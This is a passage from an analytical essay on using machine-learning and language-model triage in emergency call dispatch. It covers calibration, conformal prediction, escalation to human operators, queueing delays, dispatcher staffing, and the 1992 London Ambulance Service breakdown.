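This model ranks calls well, since every bin holds more emergencies than the one above it in the table. Its estimates are also right on average, because the expected and actual emergencies both total 1,000. But the estimates are too extreme at both ends. Under the limits above, the machine would send nobody to the 2,000 calls in bins 1 and 2. It would miss 13 emergencies there, while its estimates imply only three. The true risk in both bins is over 0.33%, so a person should have heard all of those calls. In bin 7 the error delays the ambulance, because the estimated risk of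 6% sends the call to a person when the true risk of 8% justifies sending an ambulance immediately.

The average gap between stated and true risk, a common measure of miscalibration, would not reveal the problem. It is 1.8 percentage points here, and bin 10, where an ambulance goes out anyway, contributes the most to it. The gap in bin 1 is only 0.4 points.

The usual measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. It ignores calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, and halving every stated risk would leave it unchanged. Yamin and colleagues found that language models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 for ranking on their written emergency cases, yet most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities.

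A model can also be well calibrated without separating high-risk calls from low-risk ones. One that gives every call in the table a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) describes a less extreme case in Uppsala, Sweden. The researchers built scores from dispatch records of 2016 and 2017 and tested them on 13,595 patients from 2018. They judged the calibration acceptable overall and for common types of call. But to catch 92% of the patients who went on to need intensive care or die in hospital, the dispatch score had to flag about three quarters of the other patients. All the scores also underestimated two-day deaths among the oldest quarter of patients, so a single threshold would protect those patients less well.

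### Gaps in the training and gaps in the call

Some of the model's uncertainty comes from gaps in its training data, such as too few carbon monoxide poisonings. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more examples would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when what the caller has said fits both a harmless condition and a deadly one, and it remains however many calls the developer collects.

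The second kind seems to be the main problem for the Singapore model described earlier. In *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2023) used 361,506 calls. Their best model agreed with the paramedics' later rating on 63.7% of the calls it trained on and 60.8% of those it didn't. Because the gap is so small, more records of the same sort would probably add little. Breathing was recorded as "not asked" in 25.8% of the records, and as normal in half of the cases that paramedics rated critical. Many of those "normal" entries were presumably correct, since a patient with a serious head injury may breathe normally, but the entry can't help a model distinguish that patient from one with a bruise.

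Asking another question can sometimes remove this kind of uncertainty. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) generated 4,041 triage conversations from a hospital emergency department's records and had a simple classifier re-estimate the patient's urgency, on a five-level scale, after each answer. The classifier's uncertainty fell from the equivalent of five equally likely levels at the start to just under three after ten rounds. It then picked the recorded level 59% of the time, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common level. A dispatch centre would have less information, because the hospital records included vital signs.

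A threshold on p can't distinguish these situations. If p is 2% after the caller's first sentence, the software should usually ask another question, but if p is still 2% after ten good answers, an eleventh question is unlikely to help.

### Correcting the probabilities

The simplest repair leaves the model alone and adjusts its output. The developer takes calls that the model did not train on, with known outcomes, and fits a curve that converts stated risk into observed frequency. Platt scaling, a common method, does it in three steps:

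1. Convert the stated probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)).
2. Find the numbers a and b for which a × log-odds + b best predicts the outcomes.
3. Convert the result back into a probability.

For the invented model, a = 0.72 and b = −0.37 work well. They change a predicted 0.1% to about 0.5% and a predicted 52% to about 42%, close to the true 0.5% and 45%. Recalibration keeps the calls in the same order, so it can't fix a model that ranks them badly.

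*ConfTriage* (2026) applies the method to a language model that assesses lung nodules for cancer. The system uses a fixed prompt to get the model's confidence, recalibrates that confidence on held-out cases, and passes some cases to a specialist model. A dispatch centre would pass them to a person instead.

Yamin and colleagues suggest skipping the correction and choosing whichever cut-off gives the lowest loss on a modest sample of locally reviewed cases. That works as long as the relation between stated risk and outcome stays stable. In dispatch, though, a modest sample may be too small. Among 1,000 calls with a true risk of 0.3%, a centre should expect three emergencies, but it has a 5% chance of finding none. So a centre that reviewed 1,000 calls rated as safe and found no emergencies could only just conclude that the risk was below 0.3%. It would need to review another 1,000 calls to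 conclude the same about older patients, and another 1,000 for callers with a language barrier.

### A set of priorities instead of one

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, and it doesn't need calibrated probabilities. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026), which predicts deaths in hospital, builds these sets in a standard way that is easy to apply to three dispatch priorities.

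The method starts with 99 past calls whose right priority is known. It scores each call as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right priority, so a higher score means a larger error. It then sorts the scores from low to high and uses the 90th as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.80, the set for a new call includes every priority whose own score is 0.80 or less, which means every priority with a probability of at least 0.20.

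| New call | High | Medium | Low | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.85 | Low |
| B | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | High, medium |
| C | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | High, medium, low |

A simple escalation rule would let the machine handle call A and send B and C to a person. With a stricter cut-off than 0.20, a call can also have an empty set, and that call should go to a person too.

The guarantee assumes that the new call comes from the same pool as the 99 old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This assumption, called exchangeability, fails if new calls differ systematically from the old ones.

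Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all calls. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) warns that sets can reach it by covering only the easy cases. In dispatch, if 1% of calls are high priority, a system could leave "high" out of the set every time and still be right for 90% of calls overall. The true figure also depends on which past calls are in the sample, a weakness that *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) considers serious for clinical use. With samples of 99 calls, the true figure would be below 85% for about 6% of samples.

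A better version for dispatch computes a separate cut-off for each priority. It calculates the one for "high" using only calls that really were high priority, so 90% of such calls will have "high" in their set. The drawback is that the sets become less specific. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used this version to predict preterm births. Coverage came close to the 90% target, but 72.7% of the sets contained both possible answers. A dispatch centre with that result would escalate nearly three calls in four.

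Call A shows why 90% is too low in any case. Its set contains only "low", yet the model gave the call a 3% chance of being high priority. If that estimate is accurate, the cost rule would send the call to a person. Raising the required frequency makes the sets larger. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found this with language models, though better models needed smaller sets.

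A model's uncertainty estimates are least reliable when it is used on a different population. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for kidney disease. Each gave a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Four models met that target on patients from the original dataset. On patients from a different source, all five models' sets included the right answer less than 25% of the time.

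### Repeated answers and unfamiliar calls

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Self-consistency treats agreement among those answers as a sign of confidence. The software gives the model the same call ten times, and if seven answers are "urgent" and three are "can wait", it treats confidence as 70% and hands the call to a human. This doesn't require access to the model's inner workings, and outcome data is needed only to turn the 70% into a real probability.

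Agreement between repeated runs is a weak signal for the calls that matter most in dispatch. If the model would answer "urgent" only 0.3% of the time, ten runs will all answer "can wait" in 97% of cases, so the method can't distinguish a 0.3% risk from zero. Agreement also measures how consistent the model is, not how accurate it is. Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities in a way that earlier work had found stable under repeated sampling, but most of the models were still badly calibrated.

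Software can also check whether a call resembles the training data. One method represents each call as a list of numbers, measures how far a new call is from the nearest training calls, and escalates it to a human if it is farther away than, say, 99% of ordinary calls. This should catch calls in a language the model never trained on or calls about a chemical leak at a factory. Lee and colleagues found no outlier detection in any of the 18 dispatch studies they reviewed.

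A cruder safeguard is to let the model decline to classify a call. In *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a simulated dispatcher assigns each call to one of 32 complaints or to a fallback category, "Lack of Information". Four physicians rated the advice and the dispatching in 100 simulated cases, but their ratings don't show whether the dispatcher used the fallback when it should have.

### What goes wrong on a real call

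Speech recognition comes before all of these checks, and they can all miss its errors. The usual measure of these errors is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposed system for Caribbean emergency lines, gives typical rates of under 5% for standard English. For Jamaican Patois, it cites a study in which extra training on local speech cut the rate from 89% to 30%. That training used broadcasts, but emergency calls are noisier, and callers under stress tend to shift into broader dialect.

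In the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, the best of three speech recognisers tested by Costa and colleagues got 42% of words wrong. On simulated French calls, the error rate was 16% after training on similar material and 36% for Whisper, OpenAI's general-purpose recogniser. Tone of voice is not an easy substitute for the words. TRIDENT cites a system that recognised emotions with 63% accuracy in the laboratory and 45.6% on real emergency calls, and points out that a caller can sound just as frantic about lost keys as about a house fire.

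Suppose a caller says "he's not breathing" and the transcript drops the "not". "He's breathing" is a clear and common sentence, so the triage model gives a low risk, the conformal set contains one priority, ten repeated answers agree, and the outlier check flags nothing. Any warning would have to come from the audio, for instance the recogniser's confidence in that word. Lee and colleagues recommend fallback procedures for both incomplete audio and low-confidence predictions, and the two should be separate triggers.

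Callers can also be wrong. In *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2021) reviewed 32 studies of how call-takers recognise cardiac arrest and found that misunderstandings about breathing often caused missed arrests. In one study, callers gave contradictory information about consciousness in 54% of the unrecognised arrests. Some call-takers told researchers that they trust the caller's description of breathing until it proves inaccurate.

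A calibrated model can partly account for inaccurate descriptions. If 1% of past patients described as "breathing normally" were in cardiac arrest, the model should never put the risk below 1% when that description is all it has. But it can learn this only from what crews or hospitals found. If a developer trains it on the call-takers' own codes, it will learn that those patients were not in cardiac arrest.

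When an emergency is rare, even a weak detector can look reliable, because nearly all the calls it does not flag are not emergencies of that kind. Lee and colleagues report that the Danish cardiac-arrest detector was right about 99.9% of the calls it did not flag, even though it missed about 15% of arrests. Only about seven in every thousand calls involved an arrest, so a detector that never flagged a call would be right 99.3% of the time.

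Calibration can also worsen over time, when a new script, a new ambulance policy or a bad flu season changes how many callers with a given description are seriously ill. The stated risks can then all be too high or too low by the same factor, while the ranking looks as good as before. Spangler and colleagues found that their scores held up in the year after the training data, which is encouraging but covers only one year in one region. To notice drift, a centre has to keep tracking the outcomes of calls that the machine handled alone, for example by having people review a random sample.

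### Language models on triage tests

Published scores for language models vary too much between tests for a single under-triage rate to describe them. Yamin and colleagues' main comparison used tidy written cases. With no instruction about costs, the models other than ChatGPT Health caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and wrongly referred 12% to 28% of the other cases. For comparison with people, Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency-department visits in which 3.3% met the definition of under-triage.

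Tests of the models' stated confidence are fewer and mostly discouraging. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) summarises earlier work outside triage. In that work, language models could judge whether their own answers were correct if asked in a suitable format, but their estimates of whether they knew an answer could be poorly calibrated on new tasks. *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) compared three emergency-department models, including one language model, and found that calibration differed between triage classes. If that held in dispatch, applying the same confidence correction to every call would not be enough.

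The test closest to a dispatch decision uses video instead of calls. In *DispatchRAG*, Adhipradhana, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) labelled each of 500 dashcam clips of crashes with one of four urgency levels and the services to send, following Japanese protocols. In their system, one model describes the clip in words, a search step finds the relevant rules, and a second model applies them. They compared it with three general models that received the same video frames and rules and produced the whole plan in one step.

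Their system gave the exact urgency level in 47% of clips, compared with 23% to 35% for the other systems. It over-triaged less often (28% compared with 43% to 60%) but under-triaged more often (25% compared with 13% to 22%). The ambulance decisions show the same trade-off. Of the 500 crashes, 320 needed an ambulance and 180 did not.

| System | Missed dispatches (of 320) | Needless dispatches (of 180) | Accuracy |
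|---|---|---|---|
| DispatchRAG | 62 | 58 | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25 | 115 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9 | 146 | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 175 | 64% |
| Send to every crash (added for comparison) | 0 | 180 | 64% |

Adhipradhana and colleagues conclude that their system is the safest and best balanced of the four. The results support "balanced", but "safest" is hard to defend because the system missed nearly one in five crashes that needed an ambulance. Its errors do the least total harm only if a missed dispatch is less than about 1.5 times as bad as a needless one. Once a miss is about four times as bad, sending an ambulance to every crash beats all four systems. This is partly because 64% of crashes in the test set needed an ambulance, and sending one every time would do much worse on an ordinary mix of calls.

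They also call their system the best calibrated, meaning it keeps both over-triage and under-triage low. The system assigns a level without a probability, so the result doesn't show whether it could recognise when it is unsure. That ability would be useful in cases like one minor collision, where two of the general models described a pedestrian and an overturned truck that weren't in the clip. GPT-5.4-mini described the scene correctly but still sent too much help. A different threshold might have fixed GPT-5.4-mini's error, but not the other two.

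### What a published threshold is worth

The 11 model-development studies in Lee and colleagues' review all lacked a calibration check and a test on independent data. Suppose one of them had reported that escalating every call scored above 5% catches 95% of emergencies. A dispatch centre couldn't compare that 5% with a limit worked out from costs, because a score of 5% might not mean a 5% chance of an emergency. It also couldn't assume the model would catch 95% of emergencies among its own calls, because that figure describes only the records it came from.

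Spangler and colleagues checked their models' calibration but still think the models are unlikely to work well if another region applies them directly, and they advise retraining on local data. The cues callers give also differ between places. In one study in Kirby and colleagues' review, callers described the patient as blue or purple in 16.5% of cardiac arrests, while a team in Iran dropped "turning blue" from its checklist because callers there rarely mentioned it.

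A centre that wants a threshold therefore has to work out its own. It can run the model silently on live calls, follow up what happened to the patients, including those the model rated as safe, and then choose the threshold. Until then, fixed conditions like those in New Orleans are easier to defend, because they don't depend on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

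## What happens when too many cases are escalated

The cost rule described earlier applies to one call at a time, but escalated cases all go to the same few people. When those people are busy, each new case can lengthen the wait for others, so c_H, the cost of asking a person, rises with the backlog.

### Four operators and one queue

Suppose software answers 300 calls an hour and escalates some of them to four operators, who spend an average of three minutes on each. Together the operators can finish 80 cases an hour. If the software escalates 60, the operators are busy only three quarters of the time, yet about half the cases have to wait.

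The Erlang C formula, a standard tool for planning telephone staffing, shows why. It starts from the load a, which is the number of cases arriving per minute times the minutes each one takes. At 60 cases an hour, a is 1 × 3 = 3, so on average three of the four operators are busy. The probability that a new case finds all four busy is

P = X / (1 + a + a²/2 + a³/6 + X), where X = (a⁴/24) × 4/(4 − a).

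The mean wait is P × 3 minutes / (4 − a). When a = 3, X is 13.5 and the other terms in the denominator add up to 13. P is therefore 13.5/26.5, or 51%, and the mean wait is about 92 seconds. At 72 cases an hour, a rises to 3.6, the spare capacity (4 − a) falls from 1 to 0.4, and the mean wait rises to about 355 seconds.

| Escalations an hour | Share of the 300 calls | Time operators are busy | Cases that wait | Mean wait | Answered within 15 seconds |
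|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 12% | 44% | 12% | 9 s | 90% |
| 48 | 16% | 60% | 29% | 32 s | 75% |
| 60 | 20% | 75% | 51% | 92 s | 53% |
| 72 | 24% | 90% | 79% | 355 s | 24% |
| 76 | 25% | 95% | 89% | 802 s | 12% |

Increasing escalations by a fifth, from 60 to 72, nearly quadruples the delay. At 80 or more, the queue keeps growing for as long as cases arrive at that rate.

Most of the added delay falls on callers whom the software would have escalated anyway. The 12 extra cases wait about 71 minutes in total, while the other 60 wait a total of 263 minutes longer than they would have without the extra 12. A designer who counts only the wait of the case being escalated will therefore set the threshold too low and escalate too many cases.

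Even with that narrower count, the longer wait considerably lowers the risk at which the machine should send an ambulance by itself. In the earlier example, where the person makes no mistakes, the wait did 5% as much harm as a missed emergency, and the machine did best to send an ambulance by itself once the risk passed about 12%. If that 5% was for a 92-second wait and the harm grows in proportion to time, a 355-second wait does about 19% as much harm as a miss, and the threshold drops to about 3.4%.

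The formula assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average, that operators take them in order, and that nobody hangs up. Emergency calls come in bursts, such as the 20 or more about a single New Orleans crash, and bursts make waits longer. But 355 seconds is a long-run average, and a busy hour that starts with an empty queue may end before the wait gets that long. A centre can also take urgent cases first, although the software often escalates a case because it can't determine how urgent the case is.

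Staffing changes have equally large effects. Adding a fifth operator cuts the mean wait at 72 cases an hour from 355 seconds to 53. If one of the four is off sick, the other three can finish at most 60 cases an hour, so at 60 escalations an hour the queue never settles at a stable length.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

A fixed threshold that suits an average hour will leave operators idle at four in the morning and overload them on a Saturday night. Saketos and colleagues work out how the threshold should change with conditions. For each new case, their system either accepts the language model's answer or adds the case to the queue for an expert, based on how many cases are already waiting and how confident the model is in its answer.

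There are three costs. A wrong answer that the system lets stand costs c_e, each expert review costs c_exp, and each case in the queue costs c_hold for every step that it waits. If h is the probability that the model is right at its present confidence level, and b is the number of cases waiting, the best policy is to escalate only when

c_e × (1 − h) > M(b).

The left side is the expected cost of the machine's error. M(b), the marginal cost of escalating, is the cost of the review plus the expected rise in all later costs from adding one more case to the queue. Those later costs include longer waits for future cases and mistakes the machine makes on future cases because the queue is too long to escalate them.

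In the paper's experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each step of waiting. The queue holds at most eight cases, and at each step there is a 35% chance that an expert finishes one. If no more cases arrive, the paper's formulas reduce to M(b) = 0.25 + 0.0857 × (b + 0.65), which gives the following thresholds.

| Cases already waiting | Marginal cost of one more | Escalate if the chance of a wrong answer is above |
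|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 48% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 65% |
| 6 | 0.82 | 82% |
| 8 | Queue full | Never |

These are the lowest thresholds the system would use. When more cases are on the way, each one in the queue also delays later ones, so M(b) is higher. With six cases waiting, the system lets an answer stand even if it is 80% likely to be wrong. That is tolerable for an exam question, but in dispatch a missed emergency would do far more harm than a review. The risk threshold would therefore be much lower, though it would still rise with the backlog.

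To use the rule, a dispatch centre would have to replace the left side with the machine's expected loss from the earlier cost rule, min(p·C_M, (1−p)·C_F). It would also need more than one waiting cost. The paper uses the same waiting cost per step for every case in the queue, but a minute's wait matters much more to a patient in cardiac arrest than to someone with a twisted ankle.

The paper's tests used small language models on maths problems and medical exam questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and agreement among the answers served as the measure of confidence. This measure was poor on the medical questions. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two main models was right 79% of the time and the smaller 68%. On the medical questions, a version of the system that used the agreement score without adjustment had 20 to 65 times as much extra loss, compared with an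 ideal policy, as the best version that learned from experts' answers.

The system learns only from the cases it escalates, and only after an expert reviews them, so a long queue also delays its learning. In dispatch it could learn from more cases, because a crew still sees the patient when the machine sends it without human review. It would get no feedback only on calls where it sends nobody and no person listens.

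A moving threshold leaves the most calls to the machine without expert review when the backlog is longest, so the centre learns least about the machine's accuracy in its busiest hours. This does no harm in the paper's model, which assumes that the mix of cases and the machine's accuracy stay constant however busy the experts are. A heatwave or a chemical leak breaks that assumption because it lengthens the queue and changes what is wrong with the callers at the same time. The machine then relies on accuracy figures from ordinary days.

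### The version built for content moderation

Social media companies have had this problem on a far larger scale. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month. They say companies typically score each post for expected harm and use two fixed cut-offs. Software removes posts above the upper cut-off, keeps posts below the lower one, and sends the rest to people.

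Instead of using cut-offs, their rule sends a post to a person if the weighted expected loss from relying on the software's decision is larger than the harm from delay. The expected loss is added up over the time that users go on viewing the post. They estimate the harm from delay by counting the posts of the same type already waiting. If the weighted loss for some type of post is 5, for example, the system sends such posts for review as long as fewer than five are waiting.

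A count is much easier to compute than the forecast of all later losses that Saketos and colleagues' rule requires. The count-based rule also suits surges better, because its mathematical guarantee covers arrivals and staffing that vary over time. If software alone or people alone handle every post, the average loss beyond the ideal grows at least in proportion to the longest time that a post stays in view. Under the count-based rule, the guaranteed limit on that loss grows with the square root of that time, so if the time is 100 times longer, the limit is 10 times higher.

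Dispatch would benefit from counting the backlog separately for each type of call. If forty people rang about one crash, the threshold for escalating the forty-first crash call would rise, but a suspected cardiac arrest could still go to a person. With a single backlog, as in Saketos and colleagues' model, the crash calls raise the threshold for every caller.

Lykouris and Weng's rule for choosing which case a person reviews next would not suit emergency dispatch. In their system, the next free reviewer takes a post of the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how long that type takes to review, so a lone cardiac arrest would come last. A dispatch centre would have to keep the separate counts for each type of case but take cases in order of urgency.

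To get the missing feedback, the paper's system can put one post at a time at the front of the review queue when it is still uncertain about that type of post and a label would improve later decisions. It can do this even if there is little other reason to review the post. A dispatch centre could hardly make a real emergency wait to gather this information. Its staff could get similar information by listening to recordings of machine-handled calls in quiet hours, as long as the recordings include calls from busy hours.

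### Imperfect experts and surges

Emergency call-takers sometimes get the answer wrong, as the research on missed cardiac arrests shows, but both papers assume that the person is always right. Dropping this assumption has two consequences.

The person's expected loss, L_H, goes back on the right side of the inequality, which makes escalation less worthwhile. If fatigue also makes people less accurate, this effect grows as the queue gets longer. In the earlier example, where the person missed 10% of emergencies, escalation was worthwhile up to a risk of 6.4%. If strain raised the miss rate to 20%, that limit would fall to 3.3%.

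The second consequence is that the feedback can be wrong. If a mistaken caller leads both the system and the call-taker to classify the patient as able to wait, the system records its mistake as a correct answer and becomes more confident on the next similar call, and only the patient's outcome can correct this.

Under either paper's rule, the machine acts alone most often during a surge in calls, which is when many people would least want it to. A reasonable defence is that an operator who can't pick up for six minutes can't help the caller during that time. New Orleans lets its agent answer crash calls only when all call-takers are busy, for much the same reason.

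The defence is weaker when ambulances are also short. The cost of a needless run, C_F, then rises along with c_H, because an ambulance sent to someone who could have waited is unavailable to someone who can't. Suppose a surge multiplies both costs by five, raising C_F from 1 to 5 and c_H from 0.3 to 1.5, while a missed emergency still costs 100 and the person makes no mistakes. The risk above which the machine sends an ambulance by itself stays at 70%, but the risk below which it sends nobody rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. A call with a 1% chance of being life-threatening, which would go to a person on a quiet night, would therefore get neither an ambulance nor a human review during the surge.

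Those numbers are invented, but the change would go in the same direction with other numbers, because the lower limit is c_H divided by C_M. A centre that finds this result unacceptable should set in advance a level of risk above which a caller always gets either a person or an ambulance, however long the queue. To do this, it has to accept longer waits, add staff, or arrange to pass calls to a neighbouring centre.

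### How much spare capacity dispatch centres have

Staff at many American centres have little attention to spare even before software escalates cases to them. The national standard is to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds, according to Willamette Week's *The City’s Dispatch Bureau Dramatically Reduces 911 Call Wait Times Since 2022* (2026). In the Erlang example, four operators can meet that standard only up to about 35 cases an hour, a load that leaves them idle more than half the time.

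Mother Jones' *America's 911 system is facing its own emergency* (2026) reports that more than 123,000 callers in Oakland, California, waited at least 40 seconds in 2023, 40% of that year's total. On 4 July that year, a woman who was haemorrhaging a few weeks after giving birth and her husband both called 911 repeatedly, but nobody answered. A few weeks later, the state told Oakland to answer the vast majority of calls within 15 seconds or risk losing its funding. A second article, Mother Jones' *America’s 911 system is in the throes of its own emergency* (2026), reports that hundreds of thousands of callers nationwide are left on hold each year and attributes this partly to understaffing.

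Portland, Oregon, shows both how much staffing matters and how slowly it changes. Willamette Week's figures come from a city audit.

| | July 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained senior dispatchers | 63 | 91 |
| Vacancies | 33 | 6 |
| Mean wait for a 911 call | 77 s | 18 s |

The mean wait fell by more than three quarters when the number of senior dispatchers rose by 44%. Adding staff to a queue near capacity shortens waits disproportionately, although a change in call volume may also have contributed. Portland answered 29% of calls within 15 seconds in July 2022, and it was still below the 90% standard in January 2026.

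The improvement took three and a half years. Dispatchers who finished their training in that period needed 26 months on average, and only two of 39 finished within the target of 18 months. About 46% of trainees quit or lost their jobs, and the city spent $3.4 million on people who never completed the course. A centre that is escalating too many cases therefore can't hire and train enough dispatchers within the year to handle them, and has to change the escalation threshold instead.

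The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch and the National Association of State 911 Administrators surveyed 774 centres in 48 states and put the average vacancy rate at about 25% from 2019 to 2022 (*America's 911 Workforce Is in Crisis*, 2023). In the Erlang example, four operators can handle 60 cases an hour, but a 25% vacancy rate would leave only three, which is too few.

The figure may not show how many posts were empty, because the report says "vacancy or attrition" was calculated by comparing the number of people who left each year with the number of authorised posts. That measures turnover, which can be high at a centre with few unfilled posts if it replaces everyone who leaves. The report is also inconsistent about how many centres had more than 70% of posts unfilled, with 13 in the text and 23 in the chart.

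According to the same survey, the average centre lost three trainees and four experienced staff in 2022, up from two and three in 2019. About 71% of centres used mandatory overtime to cover gaps, and 16% brought in crews or officers from the field. Centres most often said that staff left because of working hours (46%), a better opportunity elsewhere (44%), pay (33%) and stress (30%). Only 2% mentioned repeated changes of technology. Still, 70% of centres said they would have enough people if they could fill every authorised post.

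California's emergency services office (Cal OES) found similar strain in its *California PSAP and Staffing Study 2024*. The 695 call-takers and dispatchers surveyed worked 48 hours a week on average, and 38% said that every shift at their centre ran below minimum staffing. Of the 71 centres that answered a separate survey, 16% put their staffing below 69% and another 28% put it between 70% and 79%. People under strain may have been more likely to answer, and according to the study, the survey of centres was small.

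The newest figures come from a survey that Carbyne, which sells emergency-call software, ran with the National Emergency Number Association. Carbyne's *Third Annual Pulse of 9-1-1 Report Finds Burnout, Cyber Vulnerabilities* reports that the share of centres with open positions fell from 82% in 2024 to 74% in 2025, while burnout replaced hiring as the main staffing problem. Carbyne's *From Pressure to Progress*, which draws on the same 1,379 responses, reports that 68% of operators reported stress before their shifts and that the most common symptom was lower productivity. Carbyne has a commercial interest in showing that centres need help, so the fall in vacancies is more believable than the findings on burnout and stress.

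If stress does slow people down, it adds to the queue directly. In the Erlang example, if operators took 3.6 minutes over each case instead of 3, 60 cases an hour would be as much work as 72 at the normal pace, and the mean wait would be about seven minutes.

The evidence is less clear on how many more mistakes dispatchers make when they are overloaded. Cal OES says that short staffing leads to overwork and "potential errors", but its key findings cover hours, vacancies and wellbeing, and include no error rate. IAED and NASNA did not measure errors either. A centre that wants to include fatigue in its escalation rule would have to measure its effect on errors, for example by comparing call-takers' decisions with patients' outcomes at different queue lengths.

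### London, October 1992

The clearest case of machine-generated work overwhelming a dispatch room occurred at the London Ambulance Service, then the largest in the world, and involved no AI. On 26 October 1992, the service switched fully to a new computer-aided dispatch system. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how, within hours, callers were waiting minutes for an answer and several ambulances were going to the same incident while other incidents got none.

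Under the original manual system, staff wrote each call on a paper form, which a conveyor belt carried to the people who chose an ambulance. The new system was meant to automate nearly all of this. For most calls, the computer would propose the best ambulance, and the call-taker who had answered would see the incident through. Only the most complex cases would go to a specialist called an allocator. No other British emergency service had tried to automate this much, and London planned to do it in one step.

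The software could choose the nearest free ambulance only if it had the correct location and status of every vehicle. Crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle, and some pressed the wrong button, or none, during a difficult job. Messages were lost in radio black spots or got stuck when many crews logged on at once. Sometimes a crew took a different vehicle from the one the computer had assigned.

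Staff had coped with much of this for months, while the service used only part of the new system. They took calls on the computer but still worked in three divisions, kept paper printouts, corrected the computer's records and overrode its suggestions when these looked wrong. On 26 October managers removed the paper, rearranged the room and merged the divisions into one citywide operation. They also separated allocators from the radio operators who talked to crews, and told staff to use only the ambulances the computer proposed. After these changes staff could no longer easily correct the software, which was the same as before.

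The system started at seven in the morning, and staff kept up while the load was light. As incidents accumulated, the number of wrong records grew. Whenever the computer lost track of a vehicle or a job, it produced an exception message for staff to resolve. If a crew's reports did not arrive in the expected order, it also put the incident back on the list of those needing attention, even though the incident already had an ambulance. Unresolved messages generated further messages. The lists slowed the computer down and grew so fast that entries scrolled off the top of the screen and staff missed them. The system did not sort the exceptions by urgency.

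Because fewer vehicles were correctly recorded as free, the computer proposed more distant ones and took longer to find them. At one point someone cleared the whole queue of exception reports to speed up the system, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance.

Meanwhile, patients and relatives rang back to ask where their ambulance was. There were too few call-takers, and the average time to answer peaked at about ten minutes. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry found that the delays had largely caused the extra calls, although Tech Monitor reported at the time that the crash had followed 600 calls more than the usual 2,300 or so. Most of the extra calls were duplicates and call-backs, and the service carried fewer patients on each of the two days than on an average day that October.

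This is a serious limitation of the Erlang calculation, which assumes that the arrival rate doesn't depend on the wait. If 60 people call each hour and one in five rings back, the operators get 72 calls an hour and the mean wait rises from 92 seconds to 355, which gives more people a reason to ring back. The exceptions also had common causes, so many came at once. Automated triage could fail in the same way if, for instance, a fault in the speech recogniser lowered its confidence scores on every call and sent them all to the same few people.

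The service returned to its partly manual method on the afternoon of 27 October. The inquiry concluded that the computer had not failed in a technical sense on those two days and had, overall, done what its designers intended. It did crash on 4 November, shortly after two in the morning. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance went out, and the backup server did not take over. Everyone noticed the stop, and staff went back to paper. The night was quiet, so the disruption was small, and the crash did less damage than the system had done in October, when it kept running while its queues grew.

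Newspapers linked up to 20 deaths to the October breakdown, and a union said the computer had directly led to patients dying. The inquiry did not confirm this. It said only coroners' courts could decide whether a late ambulance had caused a death, and that coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 without blaming the service in any of them. It also said the service had often responded too slowly over the years, and that the delays had caused a great deal of distress. Its report came out less than four months after the breakdown, so it could not cover inquests that finished later.

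## What dispatchers did with machine advice in two randomized trials

A centre that escalates a case needs to know what the person who receives it will add. That depends both on her unaided accuracy and on how she uses the machine's advice, which is usually on her screen and which she can follow or ignore. Two randomized trials in emergency dispatch have measured how people use such advice, and Lee and colleagues, who searched up to August 2026, found no others. The advice changed very little in the Danish trial but changed a good many decisions in the Swedish one, probably for the better.

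### Alerts for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people and takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Nurses and paramedics question callers and also send crews, so "dispatcher" in this section covers both jobs. From September 2018 to the end of 2019, a model made with the Danish company Corti processed their calls live, recalculating the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. It flagged a call if that probability passed a set threshold.

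Den Præhospitale Virksomhed's *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), a slide deck from the city's ambulance service, illustrates the idea with a sample call. A relative first says that the man is breathing. Just over a minute into the call, the relative says that he is gasping and that it sounds like snoring. Two seconds later, an alert puts the risk above 90% and suggests chest compressions.

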